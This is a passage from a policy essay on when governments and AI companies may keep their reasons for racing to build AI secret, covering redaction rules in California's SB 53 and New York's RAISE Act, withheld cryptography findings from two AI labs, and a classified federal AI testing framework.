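| Intentions | The timing of particular operations | What the leader wants to win and what it would do with a lead |
| Conditions for slowing down | The least it would accept, while it is negotiating | The conditions themselves |
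| Claim of necessity | Nothing beyond the items above | The estimated risks of racing and of not racing |

Voters don't need to know how to train a model to decide whether beating China is worth the danger. But they need more information if a leader tells them the danger is small because the company's safety methods are good. One possible approach is the one METR used in its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, where the evaluators saw the evidence before the company redacted it.

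An estimate that China is nine months behind might come from an informant whom publication would endanger. Officials can usually publish the estimate without the source, but they have to publish their doubts too. In October 2002, the CIA released a public paper on Iraq's weapons that drew on a classified estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version had left out caveats, which made uncertain judgments look firmer. A closed committee is also a poor safeguard if its members don't read what officials send them. Members of Congress could have read the classified version before they voted to authorize the war, but few reportedly did.

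Secrecy about capabilities is harder to judge, since publishing them can calm a race or speed it up, depending on how close the competitors are. Citizens have the strongest claim to know about capabilities that could hurt them. If a model can break into banks' software, customers should know about the danger, but they don't need instructions for breaking in.

Patell and Guest consider having a president publicly vow not to abuse a lead. Hiding intentions would also rule this out, because people can't punish a president for breaking a promise they never heard.

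The conditions for slowing down are useful to voters for a similar reason. If a government has published them and they are met, people can ask why it is still racing. Negotiators can keep a much smaller secret, their bottom line, until they have a draft agreement, as they do in trade talks.

The claim that racing is necessary compares risks, so it needs at least rough estimates of them. Suppose one leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent if the country races and 2 percent if it stands aside, while another puts the chances at 30 and 31 percent. Both could truthfully say that standing aside is worse. Voters might accept racing in the first case but in the second insist that everyone look much harder for an alternative to both options.

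The hardest case is the provocative belief that a lead of a few months would be decisive. This belief is the main justification for racing, so a government that acts on it can't keep it secret and still meet Thompson's test. Officials could insist that it is too dangerous to state publicly, but they would then be relying on necessity rather than public approval. They would do better to state the belief along with their doubts about it and the conditions under which they would stop racing.

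### Companies that have no voters

Thompson wrote about officials, who act on behalf of citizens. The head of an AI company has no electorate, and companies normally keep their plans secret from competitors without asking anyone's permission.

Some philosophers think organizations have a right to keep their reasoning secret. Mokrosinska discusses the legal scholar Alan Westin, who argued that groups, including corporations, need privacy to reach their own decisions without outside pressure. She grants that group privacy may be defensible but denies that governments can claim it against citizens, because governments have to answer to citizens. A company has no such duty to the public by default, so a chief executive might seem freer than a president to hide the reasons for racing.

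But privacy covers only matters "beyond the legitimate concern of others", a description Mokrosinska quotes from the philosopher Judith DeCew. Unlike plans for its next office, a company's decision to risk a catastrophe that could kill people who have never used its products is of legitimate concern to others. Mokrosinska also thinks that Westin would probably have denied privacy to groups engaged in immoral actions, such as the Mafia. To decide whether racing is immoral, outsiders would need to know the company's reasons for it.

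The objection to deep secrets doesn't depend on elections either. As Pozen recounts, Scheppele developed it for disputes between private parties. A buyer can investigate what a seller is hiding only if the buyer knows or suspects that something is hidden. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust and that the law should normally forbid them. People exposed to danger from AI are in a worse position than Scheppele's buyers, since they can't protect themselves by refusing to buy. A company's board or shareholders can approve its secrecy, but they stand to profit from it, and most of the people at risk are not among them.

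A legislature could supply the missing authorization by listing what developers may withhold, making them say when they are withholding something and why, and letting an official inspect what they withhold. Voters who thought the list too broad could press for a narrower one. The developers' secrecy would then rest on a public rule, much as the FBI's secrecy about wiretaps does.

US courts might strike down a law that required companies to disclose their actual reasons for racing. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has given governments some room to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, but opinions are harder to compel. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. California would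 take less legal risk by asking whether a developer has set conditions for slowing down than by asking what its chief executive thinks of the Chinese government.

Any such law would also carry the consent of voters in only one state or country, though people everywhere would bear the risk. Thompson's officials have the same limitation, since a US president who races to build AI doesn't seek the consent of Canadians.

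### Redactions in California and New York

American lawmakers have so far regulated the withholding of methods and safety details, but not of reasons for racing. California enacted the first of these rules on September 29, 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives a new state office the power to write rules. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They also require a report with each new frontier model on matters such as the model's intended uses.

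New York lets developers redact these documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the developer must describe the nature and justification of each redaction where possible. California's clause is nearly the same and requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years. The clauses are similar because New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* indicates.

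These clauses come close to what Thompson wanted. Elected legislators chose the permitted grounds in public, readers can see that something is missing, and the company must give a reason. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also states that lawmakers intend "to create more transparency".

Review is weaker because a company decides for itself whether a redaction is necessary, and a ground such as public safety could cover a great deal. Someone in the attorney general's office would have to suspect a bad redaction before challenging it, though under California's five-year rule the evidence should still exist. The words "where possible" let a company barely explain a redaction, although Thompson accepted that explaining some secrets would defeat their purpose.

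The clauses also don't apply to anything a developer never had to write down. Neither law requires developers to explain why they are building AI as fast as they are, so they can leave out their race reasoning without marking a redaction, and readers get no sign that anything is missing.

California's law could require developers to disclose race reasoning in one situation. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. In April 2025, OpenAI published a framework under which it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. If such an adjustment materially changed the framework, an honest justification would have to cite the competitor. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements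 made in good faith. An executive who privately expected disaster but publicly dismissed the possibility could therefore be in legal trouble, though one who said nothing probably would not be.

Both laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer, so some of the most capable models may not count. The laws include later fine-tuning in the total, so Anthropic's figures may not settle whether its models qualify. But if training keeps getting more efficient, companies will have to publish less under these laws, even as their models become more capable.

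### The cryptography findings

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, and said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

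This secret is shallow and easy to justify. A criminal who knew the methods could use them before banks and governments had replaced the weak cryptography. Users only need to know that they should move to newer standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies told them that.

Foreign codebreakers still learned from the announcement that the weaknesses exist and that current AI can help find them, and they can now rule out the newer standards when deciding where to look. The companies and the government went ahead despite this because defenders can't act on a warning they haven't received. They may also have judged that a discovery two companies made separately wouldn't stay secret for long.

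Giving the public partial information also caused problems. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies it reported no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Officials who disclose part of a secret need to agree first on what to say.

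It is much less clear who authorized this secrecy. The companies named no law or published procedure that governed the decision, and didn't say which officials they had consulted. The charter for software flaws shows that the government can publish such a procedure, but neither company said whether anyone had followed the charter. They also didn't mention any congressional committee or independent cryptographer who could check their claim that the public faced no immediate threat. The NSA knows about the findings, but it also breaks foreign codes, so it could benefit from weak cryptography abroad. Its call for an immediate move to the new standards is some evidence that it put defence first.

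The two companies were fairly open about their rivals. In the same statement that withheld the methods, they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests that companies can, without much trouble, publish their race reasoning while keeping their methods secret.

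But outsiders can't fully test the argument. Its strength depends on how soon an adversary would have found the same weaknesses, and the withheld methods and dates are some of the best evidence about that. If the work needed a model that nobody else will have for two years, slowing down might have given the world two years to change its cryptography. A reviewer with access to the withheld evidence could at least tell the public whether it supports the companies' view.

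### A framework the public hasn't seen

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It tells agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

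If the administration had then published the framework and kept only the tests secret, it would have come much closer to meeting Thompson's requirements. Instead, it announced in August that the framework was finished but wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House didn't plan to release the framework.

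Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1 (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written on the group's behalf). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

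The government did list what it was withholding, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The list covers 30 records totaling 60 pages: the seven-page framework, 28 messages to AI companies about which trusted partners may use a model before its release, and a draft executive order, which the government identified as the record covering the framework's legal authority. Officials argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and cited confidential business information, a law on sharing cybersecurity information and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. The public therefore knows that the secrets exist and has some general reasons for them, but learned those only through a lawsuit.

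But a framework is a set of rules, and Thompson wanted officials to publish the rules. Unless they do, citizens can't tell what the government asks of companies, what happens if companies refuse or how officials choose the trusted partners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that it isn't even clear which models the framework covers. The secrecy about legal authority resembles the secret reading of the Patriot Act that officials used to justify the phone records programme.

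The government has two good replies. First, Congress openly passed the Freedom of Information Act, which allows officials to withhold properly classified documents, and a judge can review whether they have done so correctly. Second, the government may need no special power to accept companies' help if they take part voluntarily, even though, as Just Security notes, the order invokes no existing statute for a compulsory permit system.

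Much therefore depends on whether companies feel free to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, another piece by Conner, argues that the action against Anthropic made OpenAI's cooperation much less voluntary. The piece comes from an advocacy group that opposes the administration, but the sequence of events is public. If companies can't realistically refuse, the framework works like law. The Freedom of Information Act lets officials withhold documents, but it doesn't authorize them to govern by secret rules.

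The choice of who can read the framework is also odd. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large AI companies have read it, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. On Pozen's scale, it counts in the framework's favor that people outside the government know the rules. But these companies need the government's approval, so they have a reason not to complain, and secrecy may protect them from smaller competitors. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right have asked for the framework's release, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

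The administration could publish much more without revealing how it tests models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) cites decades of export controls in which the government published technical thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, De Mooy wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the criteria for trusted partners, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Under this proposal, developers could appeal, and a model could go ahead if the review ran out of time. Because there are so few frontier developers, even yearly figures might reveal something about a particular company, but that would only justify delaying some of the details, not withholding the rules.

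A court can order officials to release documents they have wrongly withheld, but in this kind of case it can't decide whether the framework is wise. Congress could do that through hearings or a new law, and several senators have already written to the administration for information. The administration has made its ambition to win the race public, in an order that refers to enhancing "our global AI dominance", but has hidden the rules by which it reviews dangerous models. This is close to the opposite of what the argument for secrecy recommends.
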